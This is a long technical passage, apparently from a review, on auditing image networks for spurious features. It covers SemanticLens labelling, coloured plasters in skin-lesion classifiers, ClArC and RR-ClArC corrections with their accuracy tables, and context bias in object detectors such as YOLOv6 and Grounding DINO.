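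They summarised the comparison with the AUC, or area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph $x$ scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture $x'$, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(f(x) > f(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P\big(f(x) = f(x')\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's score for "ox". For example, if three ox photographs score 9, 7 and 5 and two generated pictures score 6 and 2, the photograph scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 1 means that every ox photograph outscores every generated picture, and 0.5 is what one would expect from a score that had nothing to do with oxen.

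The researchers tested an Indian person, a palm tree and a cart. Unlike the other two, the cart had been found by matching neurons against a list. Each feature alone gave an AUC above 0.98, so a picture without an ox outscored a picture of one in fewer than 2 of every 100 pairs. Pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees gave an AUC of 0.91, so they outscored pictures of an ox in about 9 of every 100 pairs. For more than half of these ox-free pictures, "ox" was among the network's top five classes out of a thousand.

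The AUC compares the "ox" score between pictures, while the top-five figure compares "ox" with the other classes on the same picture. A generated picture can therefore have a much lower "ox" score than most real pictures of oxen and still have "ox" among its top five classes, especially if no other class fits it well.

A high AUC also doesn't show that a feature has no influence. Suppose real oxen score between 12 and 20, ordinary pictures without oxen score around 0, and a palm tree raises that score to 10. The AUC for palm trees would be 1 despite this increase. Measuring the influence of palm trees requires a baseline, such as otherwise similar generated pictures with oak trees.

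Using generated pictures has two further problems. They look somewhat different from photographs, which alone could help separate the two groups and raise the AUC. Stable Diffusion may also have learned to associate carts with oxen, in which case some of the pictures might contain an unrequested ox, which would lower the AUC. Someone would have to check the pictures to rule this out.

Given these problems, the most convincing evidence comes from running the same pictures through a VGG-16. The relevance analysis had found palm tree neurons in the ResNet but not in the VGG-16, though both networks used concepts related to carts and savannas. When the prompt put the Indian person and the cart in a savanna, the AUC fell below 0.9 for both networks. When palm trees replaced the savanna, the ResNet was affected much more than the VGG-16, as the relevance scores had indicated. An oddity in the generated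 pictures is unlikely to explain this difference, because both networks received the same ones.

This shows not only that the network uses the features, but that together they can push "ox" towards the top of its predictions without an ox. It doesn't show that correct predictions depend on them. A network could respond to palm trees and carts and still recognise an ox in an empty field from its horns. One could test for that dependence by removing the palm trees from photographs of oxen, or switching off the palm tree neuron, and checking whether the network still predicted "ox". Dreyer and colleagues don't report this experiment for oxen, but they did remove neurons in a network for detecting melanoma, with disappointing results for some artifacts.

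### An audit of 26 more classes

To check whether the ox was an unusual case, Dreyer and colleagues audited the same network on 26 other classes, including red foxes and soap dispensers.

An audit of this kind starts from written lists of concepts. With a list $V$ of valid concepts and a list $S$ of spurious ones, each neuron gets two scores:

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in V} a_k(v), \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{q \in S} a_k(q).$$

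Ideally, every neuron relevant to a class has a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. For the ox, the researchers used a list of valid concepts, such as "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and a list of spurious ones, such as "palm tree" and "cart". For the 26 other classes, they wrote only lists of about fifteen valid concepts each and inspected the ten most relevant neurons per class.

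Every class had at least one relevant neuron that did not match a valid concept. The network used snow to recognise shovels, children to recognise screwdrivers, and Black people to recognise steel drums.

These examples are troubling, but "none of 26" is less dramatic than it sounds, because a single unmatched neuron is enough for a class to fail. A neuron can also go unmatched because the list is incomplete or because the embedding model placed it badly. The share of each class's relevance that goes to spurious neurons would be more informative. Dreyer and colleagues suggest measures along these lines but leave it to later work to test whether such measures predict actual misbehaviour. They report the generated-image test only for oxen, so relevance is the only evidence for the shovels and screwdrivers.

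The lists are uneven. The valid concepts for "red fox" include "Running through snow" and "Camouflaged in grass", and those for "pier" include "Open water view". Snow therefore counts as valid evidence for a fox but as a spurious feature for a shovel. The distinction may be sensible, since foxes live in snowy places, but people also use shovels in snow. Whoever writes a list decides which concepts are valid, so a different person could get a different audit from the same network.

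### Errors from the embedding model

SemanticLens depends on an embedding model for everything it reports about a neuron's meaning. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis suffers if that model relies on spurious correlations of its own, and there is evidence that CLIP does. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines the problem by masking groups of pixels and recording how CLIP's output changes. Its results also suggest that auditors who expect to find spurious backgrounds can be too quick to blame them. An existing benchmark had attributed CLIP's errors mainly to backgrounds, but the causes were more often unusual viewpoints, changes of scale and confusion between similar categories.

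Watermarks are especially awkward because CLIP learned from text and reacts strongly to words inside pictures. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) tested a score that measures how tightly a component's top images cluster together. It was meant to predict which components of CLIP were worth switching off to stop overlaid words from causing errors. When the images had text laid over them, the score was misleading if it was computed from CLIP's vectors, since CLIP groups pictures that share words. The score remained predictive when it was computed for the same images from the vectors of DINOv2, an image model trained without language.

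A search with CLIP could therefore mistakenly identify a neuron as a watermark neuron just because its top images happen to contain lettering. DINOv2 can't process text queries, but SemanticLens also accepts pictures as queries, so an auditor could search DINOv2's space with a few watermarked pictures and check whether the same neurons come up.

Even with a good embedding model, averaging keeps whatever the top images have in common, including things the neuron ignores. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend et al., 2026), a follow-up largely by the same group, gives the example of a neuron for thatch palms that SemanticLens labelled "resort_area". These palms often grow at resorts, so the resorts were in the pictures too. Cropping should reduce the problem, but a crop that keeps everything above 1 percent of the heatmap's peak can still include much of the resort.

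Their remedy is to compare each top image $x^+$ with an image $x^-$ that CLIP considers similar but that activates the neuron less than average. They then subtract what the two have in common:

$$v = F(x^+) - \gamma\, \big(F(x^+)^\top F(x^-)\big)\, F(x^-).$$

The vectors have length one, and $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of the subtraction. If $x^+$ shows a thatch palm at a resort and $x^-$ shows a resort without one, the subtraction removes most of the resort and leaves most of the palm.

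To test the labels, the researchers generated pictures of each one and measured how strongly the neuron responded. In a ResNet50, pictures of the labels chosen by SemanticLens produced on average 28 percent of the neuron's highest activation in the dataset, compared with 34 percent for the new method's labels. Both figures are low enough to suggest that many labels are loose descriptions at best. The subtraction can also remove too much. When the comparison images for an elephant neuron showed other animals from the same habitat, full subtraction removed most of what animals have in common, and the label became "elephant_tree", a plant. The researchers corrected this by halving $\gamma$.

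The "Indian person" neuron would be a good candidate for this treatment. Pictures of farmers ploughing with oxen also show muddy fields, bare legs and wooden tools, and the neuron could be responding to any of these. Pictures of Indian people that don't activate the neuron would help narrow it down.

### What the lists leave out

Labelling is meant to reveal concepts that nobody thought of, but it does so only if the neurons for those concepts match none of the labels on the list. If a spurious neuron happens to resemble an expected concept, it gets that concept's label and nobody inspects it.

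In the ox case, the list of expected concepts that Dreyer and colleagues used to label neurons included "Pulling carts", since oxen pull carts. In the later audit, they listed "cart" as a spurious concept. A cart neuron could therefore count as expected under the first list but is a fault under the second.

According to the preprint's abstract, SemanticLens operates "without human input". The project page, Fraunhofer HHI's *SemanticLens*, has "minimal human input", which is closer to the truth because, in the ox case, people wrote the lists, inspected the unlabelled neurons, and decided that palm trees were spurious. Some of this work can be automated. Bouanani and colleagues had another model propose labels from each neuron's top images and added them to a fixed vocabulary. This raised the neurons' response to their labels by about 8 percent on average, and by about 10 percent when that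 model also saw the comparison images. But proposing the label "palm tree" doesn't settle whether a palm tree is a legitimate reason to answer "ox".

### Neurons with more than one meaning

Each neuron gets a single vector, so a polysemantic neuron's vector may describe none of its meanings well. Suppose half of a neuron's top images show cars and half show watermarks, and that the two themes have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The similarity of their average to "watermark" is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, instead of 1. If 27 of the 30 images show cars and only 3 show watermarks, the similarity drops to 0.11. A search for watermarks would then rank the neuron far below others, even though it responds to watermarks.

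Dreyer and colleagues found this kind of difficulty in VGG-16, which has many polysemantic neurons and matched the lists of valid concepts less well than wider, more accurate networks did. A low match can therefore mean that a network is hard to interpret rather than that it relies on invalid concepts.

Their own test of label quality supports the same conclusion. They generated 40 pictures for each possible label and scored a neuron's assigned label from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that no other label's pictures activated the neuron more. With ImageNet's class names as labels, SemanticLens averaged 0.75 on the ResNet50v2 and 0.64 on the VGG-16. With a larger vocabulary of 1,344 objects, parts, colours and textures, it averaged 0.45 and 0.39. Two rival methods did better with this vocabulary on the VGG-16, at 0.47 and 0.49. Labels chosen at random averaged 0.09 on the ResNet and 0.20 on the VGG-16,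 so the assigned labels are informative, but an auditor should look at the images before acting on any label.

Some neurons have one fairly abstract meaning that covers several classes. The older ResNet50, which had a shorter training run, had a neuron for mop-like textures that it used for both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with long white corded coats. The ResNet50v2 had a separate neuron for the dog. How many other classes a concept affects can thus depend on how long the network trained, even when the architecture and dataset stay the same.

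A text search for "watermark" in SemanticLens would probably not have found channel 361, because SemanticLens picks a neuron's example images by activation, and this channel's link to lettering appeared only in the relevance ranking. An auditor using SemanticLens on a network like the VGG-16 would benefit from also building neuron vectors from the images with the highest relevance and searching both sets of vectors.

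## Coloured plasters in skin-lesion images

The oxen example lacked a removal experiment, but Achtibat and colleagues ran one on medical images, with a coloured plaster as the spurious feature.

The images come from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. Some diagnoses are malignant, such as melanoma, and others are benign, such as melanocytic nevus (a common mole). Some photographs show a colourful plaster beside the lesion, and Pahde and colleagues list these plasters as occurring only with melanocytic nevi. A network can therefore reduce its training error by treating a plaster as a sign of a harmless mole. It could then miss a melanoma that has a plaster next to it, which could be fatal for the patient. Rulers and dermatologists' ink marks are spurious too, but they tend to appear beside malignant lesions, so they are more likely to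 cause false alarms.

### Linking channel 248 to plasters

Achtibat and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on the ISIC images and applied Concept Relevance Propagation, their method for following relevance through chosen channels, to an image with a plaster. In the last convolutional layer, channel 248 had the most relevance, and its reference samples showed colourful plasters. In the first layer, the most relevant channel was channel 12, which responds to yellow. Both channels were strongly active on the plaster, and their relevance was also located there.

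This is good evidence that the network used the plaster in that picture, but not that its prediction depended on the plaster. The researchers then added and removed plasters.

### Adding and removing a plaster inside the network

They edited the network's activations and left the pictures alone. Let $Z_m$ be a layer's activations for an image $m$ without a plaster, and $Z_p$ the activations for an image $p$ with one. A mask $M_p$ is 1 at the positions that the plaster covers and 0 elsewhere. The edited activations are

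$$Z_m(\alpha) = Z_m + \alpha\, M_p \circ (Z_p - Z_m),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 1$ the activations from the plaster's area replace those of the other image. Suppose channel 248 has an activation of 1 at some masked position in the image without a plaster and 9 in the image with one. Then $\alpha = 0.25$ gives $1 + 0.25 \times 8 = 3$.

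The researchers did this in the last convolutional layer for 160 randomly chosen images without plasters. On average, the score for melanocytic nevus rose most and the score for "class 0" fell most. Class 0 is melanoma if the numbering follows the paper's list of diagnoses, as it does for nevus. Channel 248 gained relevance, and so did channels 331 and 506, which also respond to plasters. The edit changed the diagnosis in at least one image.

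For the opposite edit, they took 25 images with plasters and blended in skin. They averaged the activations of a picture that showed only skin over all its positions, giving $\bar{Z}_s$, and computed

$$Z_p(\alpha) = Z_p + \alpha\, M_p \circ (\bar{Z}_s - Z_p).$$

The nevus score and the relevance of channel 248 fell together, and again the diagnosis could change. Plasters appear only with nevi in this collection, so a change away from "nevus" would usually make a correct diagnosis wrong. At least some predictions therefore depended on the plaster, whereas the researchers could not show such dependence for the watermark on the safe.

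The insertion had a similar effect in the first layer and in a middle layer. In the example shown in detail, edits closer to the input changed the score more, possibly because each position in a late layer summarises a large part of the picture. A real plaster would therefore also affect positions outside the mask, which a late edit doesn't change.

### The limits of editing activations by hand

The mask selects positions, not channels, so the edit copies the activations of all 512 channels in the plaster's area. It therefore tests the influence of the plaster but not of channel 248. Testing the channel would require blending in only its activations and leaving the other 511 channels unchanged.

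The edit also overwrites part of the image, so a mask that covers part of a lesion removes evidence of disease as well as adding a plaster. Either change could raise the nevus score. Pasting plain skin into the same place would separate the two effects. The opposite results of the two experiments count against the hidden lesion as the explanation, but they don't rule it out.

Edited activations may also differ from any that a photograph could produce. Averaged skin has no texture, and a half-blended plaster is not what the network would compute for a faded plaster. These differences could cause some of the change in the scores. The researchers report average scores and individual examples, but not how many of the 160 or the 25 diagnoses changed, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how often it would matter to a patient.

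### Auditing a melanoma network

The search for channel 248 began with a picture of a plaster. SemanticLens makes neurons searchable by text, so an auditor can instead start from what a dermatologist would look for. Its developers audited another VGG-16, which sorts lesions into "melanoma" and "other", and interpreted its neurons using a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

They based their valid concepts on the ABCDE rule, a guide to spotting melanoma by asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. These concepts included asymmetric lesions, ragged borders, a blue-white veil, large lesions and crusty surfaces. Crusty surfaces stood in for evolution, which a single photograph can't show. Their spurious concepts were hairs, plasters, reddish skin, rulers, skin markings and vignetting (darkening towards the edges of a picture).

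The network had learned concepts from both lists. It had neurons for blue-white veils and irregular streaks, which are signs of melanoma, and for the regular borders of benign lesions. It also had neuron 508 for blue plasters, neuron 272 for red skin and neuron 403 for the scale bar of a ruler. Plasters and red skin were highly relevant to "other", while the scale bar was slightly more relevant to "melanoma". The result for plasters matches what Achtibat and colleagues found.

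Red skin is harder to judge than plasters, because it is part of the patient and a doctor might sometimes have reason to consider it. The SemanticLens researchers classed it as background that should not influence the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues grouped another network's explanations for melanocytic nevi and found that one typical way this network, a ResNet50, recognised them also relied on red skin.

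The SemanticLens researchers then tried two repairs. In one, they pruned (permanently switched off) the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the layer before the output. In the other, they looked through the images that most strongly activated those neurons, removed from the training data the ones that contained artifacts, and retrained the network while overlaying handmade artifacts on random images.

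Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on test images without artifacts, most clearly for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. To create test images with artifacts, the researchers cut plasters and rulers out of real photographs and laid them over clean ones, or gave the images a reddish tint. Pruning made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20 percent. Retraining made the network much less sensitive.

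Pruning probably failed because neurons other than the 40 also carried information about the plasters. A neuron that responds mainly to lesions and a little to plasters would be labelled a lesion neuron and kept, and many such neurons together could have a large effect.

The red tint also made the network misclassify more non-melanoma images, which is odd because red skin had high relevance for "other", so the tint should have pushed these images further towards the right answer. The tint may have changed the colour of the lesions as well as the skin. The audit correctly identified that redness affects the network, but the relevance scores were a poor guide to which mistakes it would cause.

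### Finding the affected images

Removing affected images from the training data requires finding them, and a single channel can do this poorly. Pahde and colleagues ranked unseen ISIC images by how strongly they activated the best channel for plasters, and separately by their projection onto a concept vector. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is computed by going down the ranking, noting at each image with a plaster what share of the images so far have plasters, and averaging these shares. If only two images have plasters and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75.

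In a VGG-16, the best single channel scored between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the layer, while concept vectors scored between 0.98 and 1.00. The gap was smaller in a ResNet50, where single channels scored between 0.85 and 0.90 and concept vectors scored 1.00. In a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the best single channel scored 0.08 and concept vectors scored 0.96.

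A channel can have these low scores despite a high AUC. In the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16, the best channel had an AUC of 0.97, so an image with a plaster outranked an image without one 97 percent of the time. But the test set had about 2,500 images, and if most have no plaster, about 75 of those would rank above a typical image with one. Someone checking the list by hand would have to look through all 75 before reaching it.

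The labels can be wrong too. When Pahde and colleagues searched for ink marks, one of the highest-scoring images without an "ink" label contained barely visible ink. A search for rulers also found some that earlier annotators had missed. Such finds count as errors in average precision, so it can understate how well a search works.

Some artifacts affect several diagnoses. Pahde and colleagues grouped a ResNet50's channels by how the network used them. They found that exactly the same ruler channels stood apart from the rest for both melanoma and benign keratosis, a harmless growth. Cleaning only the melanoma images would therefore leave the rulers in at least one other class where the network uses them.

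### Removing the images or suppressing the concept

Anders and colleagues call deleting the affected images and retraining from scratch the most naive approach. It is easy to implement, but it discards any useful information in those images, which does the most harm when data are scarce, and retraining can take a lot of computation. With plasters, every deleted image would be a correctly labelled mole. Training without any plasters also doesn't teach a network to ignore them, which is presumably why the SemanticLens researchers added artificial plasters when they retrained.

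Anders and colleagues proposed a cheaper family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. It represents the artifact by a concept vector $h$ in one layer and changes that layer's activations to

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\, h.$$

The number $\gamma(x)$ depends on the image. The projective version needs no further training and corrects the activations whenever the network makes a prediction. It sets their component along the plaster direction $h$ to the average for clean images. If $h$ has length one and that average is $c$, then $\gamma(x) = c - h^\top a(x)$. For example, if an image scores 7 along $h$ and clean images average 2, $\gamma$ is −5.

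The augmentive version instead adds the artifact's direction to the activations of images from every class during a short period of extra training. A plaster then no longer helps the network tell a mole from a melanoma, so it has to learn to rely on other features.

Both versions act on the activations before the network computes any class score, so they suppress the concept for all classes. This can do a lot of unintended harm. Pahde and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on ISIC images after inserting their black microscope-style circle into a fifth of the melanomas. The projective version cut the model's accuracy on clean images from 85 to 42 percent. A reactive version, which makes the same correction only under certain conditions, such as when the concept vector detects the artifact, kept accuracy at 84 percent.

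### Penalising the concept for one class

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, offer a correction that can apply to one class alone, called Right Reason ClArC or RR-ClArC. Write $\tilde{f}$ for the part of the network above the layer with the concept vector. RR-ClArC trains the network a little longer with an extra penalty:

$$L_{RR}(x) = \Big(\nabla_a \big[m \cdot \tilde{f}(a(x))\big] \cdot h\Big)^2 .$$

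Multiplying the gradient $\nabla_a$ by $h$ measures how the class scores respond to a little more or less plaster. The vector $m$ selects the classes, so with a one for "nevus" and zeros elsewhere, the penalty applies only to the nevus score. If moving the activations by 0.1 along $h$ raises that score by about 0.3, the response is 3 and the penalty is its square, 9. Training reduces the penalty by making the score less sensitive to the plaster. The layers up to and including the one with the concept vector have to stay frozen, or what $h$ represents would change.

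To correct all classes, the researchers filled $m$ with values of 1 or −1, chosen at random for each class and image. This gave better results than filling $m$ with ones, which would let a rise in one score and an equal fall in another cancel and not be penalized.

They tested the method on ISIC using a faint pattern instead of plasters. They hid the pattern in the pixel values of images from one class, then measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all contained the pattern.

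| Network | No correction | Projective ClArC | Augmentive ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on clean images / on images with the hidden pattern.*

RR-ClArC gave the best accuracy on the altered images in all three networks. It lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points, so Dreyer and colleagues' statement that it did not significantly hurt clean performance is generous for that network. The method also did well on a bias that nobody had inserted. A ResNet-18 had learned from celebrity photographs that people with collars rarely have blonde hair, and RR-ClArC raised its accuracy on pictures with collars from 58.3 to 75.3 percent.

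The best evidence for correcting one class at a time comes from an experiment on ImageNet. The researchers added a timestamp to pictures of the tench, a fish, so that the network learned to associate the two. They then added timestamps to other images and noted which class scores rose sharply. This test measures the timestamp's effect on other classes directly instead of inferring it from relevance. The affected classes included "digital clock", "scoreboard" and "menu", for which digits and lettering are legitimate evidence.

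Both older versions of ClArC noticeably lowered accuracy on these classes. RR-ClArC did not when it targeted only the tench, but it lowered accuracy similarly when it targeted every class. The researchers measured the kind of harm that was only predicted for channel 361, and avoided it by limiting the correction to one class.

Correcting only the nevus score might not be enough for plasters. In the insertion experiment, a plaster also lowered the score of another diagnosis, probably melanoma, and a penalty on "nevus" alone would leave that effect in place. Since a plaster isn't legitimate evidence for any diagnosis, penalising its influence on all of them makes more sense. For redness, correcting only selected classes would be safer, because vascular lesions are often red.

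### Concept vectors that point the wrong way

All of these corrections rely on $h$ pointing in the direction the artifact moves the activations. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by inserting an artifact into an image, recording the change in activations, and measuring its cosine similarity to $h$. In a VGG-16, vectors from the usual methods, including support vector machines and logistic regression, had a similarity below 0.6 to the average change. An alternative called the signal vector scored above 0.9.

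The usual methods fit a classifier, but the direction that best separates two groups isn't always the direction from one group to the other. Suppose channel 1 responds to plasters and to bright light, while channel 2 responds only to bright light. The best way to detect a plaster is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, which cancels the light and gives the vector $(1, -1)$. But adding a plaster changes only channel 1, so the true direction is $(1, 0)$. The cosine similarity between the two directions is about 0.71.

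The signal vector measures instead how each channel varies with the concept label $t$, which is 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the rest:

$$h_{\text{signal}} = \sum_{x,t} \big(a(x) - \bar{a}\big)\big(t - \bar{t}\,\big).$$

The bars denote averages. In the example, channel 2 doesn't vary with the label as long as plasters are equally common in bright and dim pictures, so the signal vector points along $(1, 0)$. In practice, RR-ClArC recovered the most accuracy with signal vectors. Heatmaps would not have revealed which vectors were badly aligned, because on the inserted artifacts the heatmaps from those vectors looked as sensible as the others.

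The classifier's vector is still useful for finding plasters, because subtracting the light helps with that search. Pahde and colleagues used vectors from support vector machines for their searches for this reason, but they recommend signal vectors for correcting the network. An auditor who finds affected images with a classifier's vector should therefore fit a signal vector before trying to remove the concept.

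### Corrections that leave the errors in place

Even with signal vectors, RR-ClArC works better on some kinds of network than others. Pahde and colleagues added the black circle to every test image, which cut a ResNet50's accuracy from 87 to 28 percent. RR-ClArC raised it to 76 percent. A VGG-16's accuracy fell from 85 to 25 percent and recovered to 64. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 81 to 27 percent, and RR-ClArC raised it only to 31.

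Although the correction had reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity to the concept vector from 1.47 to 0.00, the circle still caused errors. The penalty covers only small changes along one direction, while a real circle can change the activations by a large amount and in other directions too. An older method, which penalises sensitivity to the pixels inside a mask of the artifact, did better on the transformer, at 59 percent.

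That method requires the artifact's location in each image, which concept-conditional heatmaps can supply. In the VGG-16, masks made from heatmaps restored accuracy to between 70 and 73 percent, compared with 73 percent for exact masks. In the ResNet50, accuracy reached only 43 to 44 percent with heatmap masks, compared with 51 percent for exact masks. Heatmaps can therefore sometimes replace hand-drawn masks, but they can't help with artifacts such as a change in brightness, which have no specific location in the image.

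## Background and hands in object detectors

A skin-lesion classifier gives one diagnosis for a whole photograph. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels it, while a segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel. Because these outputs have locations, an auditor can check whether a concept lies on the object or in its surroundings. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) made this check in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* and found detectors that recognise objects partly by their surroundings, including one that recognised surfboards partly by the people with them.

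### Choosing one object to explain

A detector returns many boxes for one image, each with a score for every class and four coordinates. If a photograph shows a horse, a rider and a hurdle, a backward pass from all the boxes at once would mix the evidence for all three. Dreyer and colleagues therefore start from one box $k$ and one class $y$:

$$R^L_{(b,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(b,c)}(x) & \text{if } b = k \text{ and } c = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

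where $f_{(b,c)}(x)$ is the score of box $b$ for class $c$. From there, relevance flows backwards as it does in a classifier, and a mask can again restrict it to one channel. The result is a concept-conditional heatmap for a single detected object. The coordinates play no part, so the heatmap helps to explain why the detector called something a horse but not why it drew the box where it did.

A segmentation network outputs a score for every class at every pixel. Here the researchers start from the scores for class $y$ at the pixels where $y$ scores highest. If three pixels score 4, 3 and 1 for "bus" and 1, 2 and 5 for "road", the starting relevances for "bus" are 4, 3 and 0. An auditor can also select part of an object, such as the wheels of the bus. In Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues' 2022 preprint, every selected pixel started with a relevance of 1, so uncertain pixels counted as much as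 confident ones.

Ordinary heatmaps add little for these networks because they often look much like the predicted box or mask. Splitting the heatmap by concept gives more detail. For a segmented bus, the preprint shows one channel that responds to wheels and another to the yellow and black of American school buses.

### Measuring how much of a concept is background

Dreyer and colleagues gave each concept a context score, which is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object. For concept $i$ and $n$ detected objects, it is

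$$C_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)\, \bar{m}_{(p,q)}(x_j)}{\sum_{p,q} a^+_{(p,q,i)}(x_j)},$$

where $a^+$ is the positive part of the heatmap at position $(p,q)$, and $\bar{m}$ is 1 in the background and 0 on the object. If a heatmap has 6 units of positive relevance on a surfboard and 2 outside it, the score for that image is 0.25.

They applied the method to two segmentation networks, a UNet for the street scenes of Cityscapes and a DeepLabV3+ for PASCAL VOC 2012. They also applied it to two detectors, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, trained on COCO 2017, a collection of everyday photographs. For the class "person", YOLOv6 had background concepts for kites, horses, beaches and surfboards in splashing water.

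The same concept can be part of the object for one class and background for another. One YOLOv6 channel responded to wavy textures in blankets on beds, in the feathers of birds and in the water around boats. An auditor therefore needs a separate context score for each class.

Using activations instead of relevance inflates the score. For example, another YOLOv6 channel responds to the spotted skin of giraffes and is active on every giraffe in a picture. When the auditor examines only one giraffe, the activations on the others fall outside that giraffe's box and count as context.

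The score also depends on how well the mask fits the object. PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes have masks that follow an object's outline, but the researchers used rectangular boxes for the detectors. The box around a diagonally held surfboard can include much of the surfer, so relevance on the surfer inside the box would count as relevance on the board.

### Relevance against activation

Dreyer and colleagues repeated the removal test that Achtibat and colleagues ran on VGG-16, and added a comparison with activation, which the earlier test lacked. For 100 random predictions per network, they switched off channels in ranked order and summarised the fall in the chosen object's score as an area, averaged over many layers.

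| Network | Activation | Relevance, positive-only rule | Relevance, near-basic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 2.83 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 2.10 | 2.52 | 3.25 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 2.43 |
| YOLOv6 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 1.42 |

*Higher values mean that removing the top-ranked channels lowered the object's score more.*

Relevance did better than activation in all four networks, presumably because a channel can be strongly active on one object in a picture and contribute nothing to the score of another. Relevance was also concentrated in fewer channels, so a person would have fewer concepts to inspect. In YOLOv6, about 22 percent of the channels accounted for 80 percent of total relevance under the positive-only rule, compared with 46 percent for activation.

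Activation gave the most similar explanations across images of the same class. This isn't necessarily a merit, since activation doesn't measure whether the network uses a feature.

### Checking the context scores

If a concept really lies in the background, changing the background should change its relevance. The researchers replaced backgrounds with noise, grey or a random colour, at full or half strength, and computed a background sensitivity

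$$S_i = \sum_j w_j\, \frac{|R_i(x_j) - R_i(\tilde{x}_j)|}{\max\{|R_i(x_j)|,\, |R_i(\tilde{x}_j)|\}},$$

where $\tilde{x}_j$ is the altered image and the weight $w_j$ is larger for images in which the concept had more relevance. A concept whose relevance falls from 4 to 1 has a sensitivity of 0.75 on that image.

Context scores from concept-conditional heatmaps typically differed from the sensitivities by 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the network, while scores from activation maps differed by 36 to 48 points. The two sets of scores had similar correlations with the sensitivities, at 0.69 for the heatmaps and 0.65 for the activation maps. Activation maps were therefore almost as good for ranking concepts by how much they depended on the background, but they greatly overstated that dependence.

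This check still only compares relevance values. The backward pass for a box starts from its class score, so if a grey background halves the score, even a channel that responds only to the object could lose half its relevance and appear sensitive to the background. Testing whether detections depend on context requires examining the detections themselves.

### Frisbees without dogs and surfboards without people

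Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 used dog concepts to detect frisbees. When they replaced a dog in one picture with background, the detector missed the frisbee.

They then switched off dog channels without changing the pictures. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent when a dog was present but made no significant difference when there was none, so switching off the channels evidently didn't harm frisbee detection in general.

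A 6 percent drop is small. The score is a logit, the raw number that the network converts into a confidence. With the usual conversion, a fall from 2 to 1.88, for example, lowers the confidence only from 88 to 87 percent. Painting out the dog may have had a larger effect because channels that the researchers left on also carried information about the dog, or because the editing disturbed the pixels around the frisbee.

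In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard. A detector can therefore gain a lot by using people to find surfboards, but very little by using surfboards to find people. As expected, switching off person concepts lowered surfboard scores more than switching off surfboard concepts lowered person scores.

The preprint shows four pictures in which the detector stopped detecting a surfboard after the researchers switched off three of the layer's 512 channels. These detections depended on the person channels, but the researchers don't report how many pictures they tried, so we can't tell from these examples how common such dependence is.

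### The hand unit in Grounding DINO

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) searched a detector by activation instead. They studied Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt. Its decoder refines the predictions and has a separate activation vector for each proposed box. They trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on these vectors from decoder layer 4. This type of autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero.

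For each unit of the autoencoder, the researchers collected the 64 boxes in COCO's validation set with the highest activation and worked out by eye what the boxes had in common. Some units responded to animals, others to legs or to people playing outdoors. One unit responded to hands and was often active when Grounding DINO predicted a knife or a cell phone, even when the object was absent or hard to see.

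The researchers suggest that the detector might sometimes use a hand as a shortcut to these predictions. A conference poster by Nandigramwar, Syed and Scholl goes further and calls such concepts "responsible for hidden failures". Neither the paper nor the poster reports switching the unit off, so they show co-activation but don't show that the unit changed any detection.

Co-activation is weak evidence here because people often hold knives and phones in photographs. A detector that recognised knives entirely by their blades could still have a hand unit that was active in most photographs of knives. The cases without a knife are more suggestive, since something else must have caused the prediction, but that could as easily have been a spoon or a shadow as the hand. It would help to know how often the detector predicts a knife for hands in general, but the researchers don't report this.

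One could measure the association by labelling the images. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of vision-language models that look for hazards on construction sites, ranks autoencoder features by how well they separate images with and without a worker or an excavator, then evaluates the chosen features on images not used in the ranking. The same procedure would show how reliably the hand unit detects hands, but not whether the unit affects "knife".

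For that, one would have to edit the activations. Let $h$ be a box's vector, $z$ the activation of the hand unit, and $d$ the direction that the unit contributes to the reconstruction. Subtracting $z\,d$ from $h$ removes the unit's contribution and changes the "knife" score $f$ by roughly

$$\Delta f \approx -z\, \nabla f(h) \cdot d .$$

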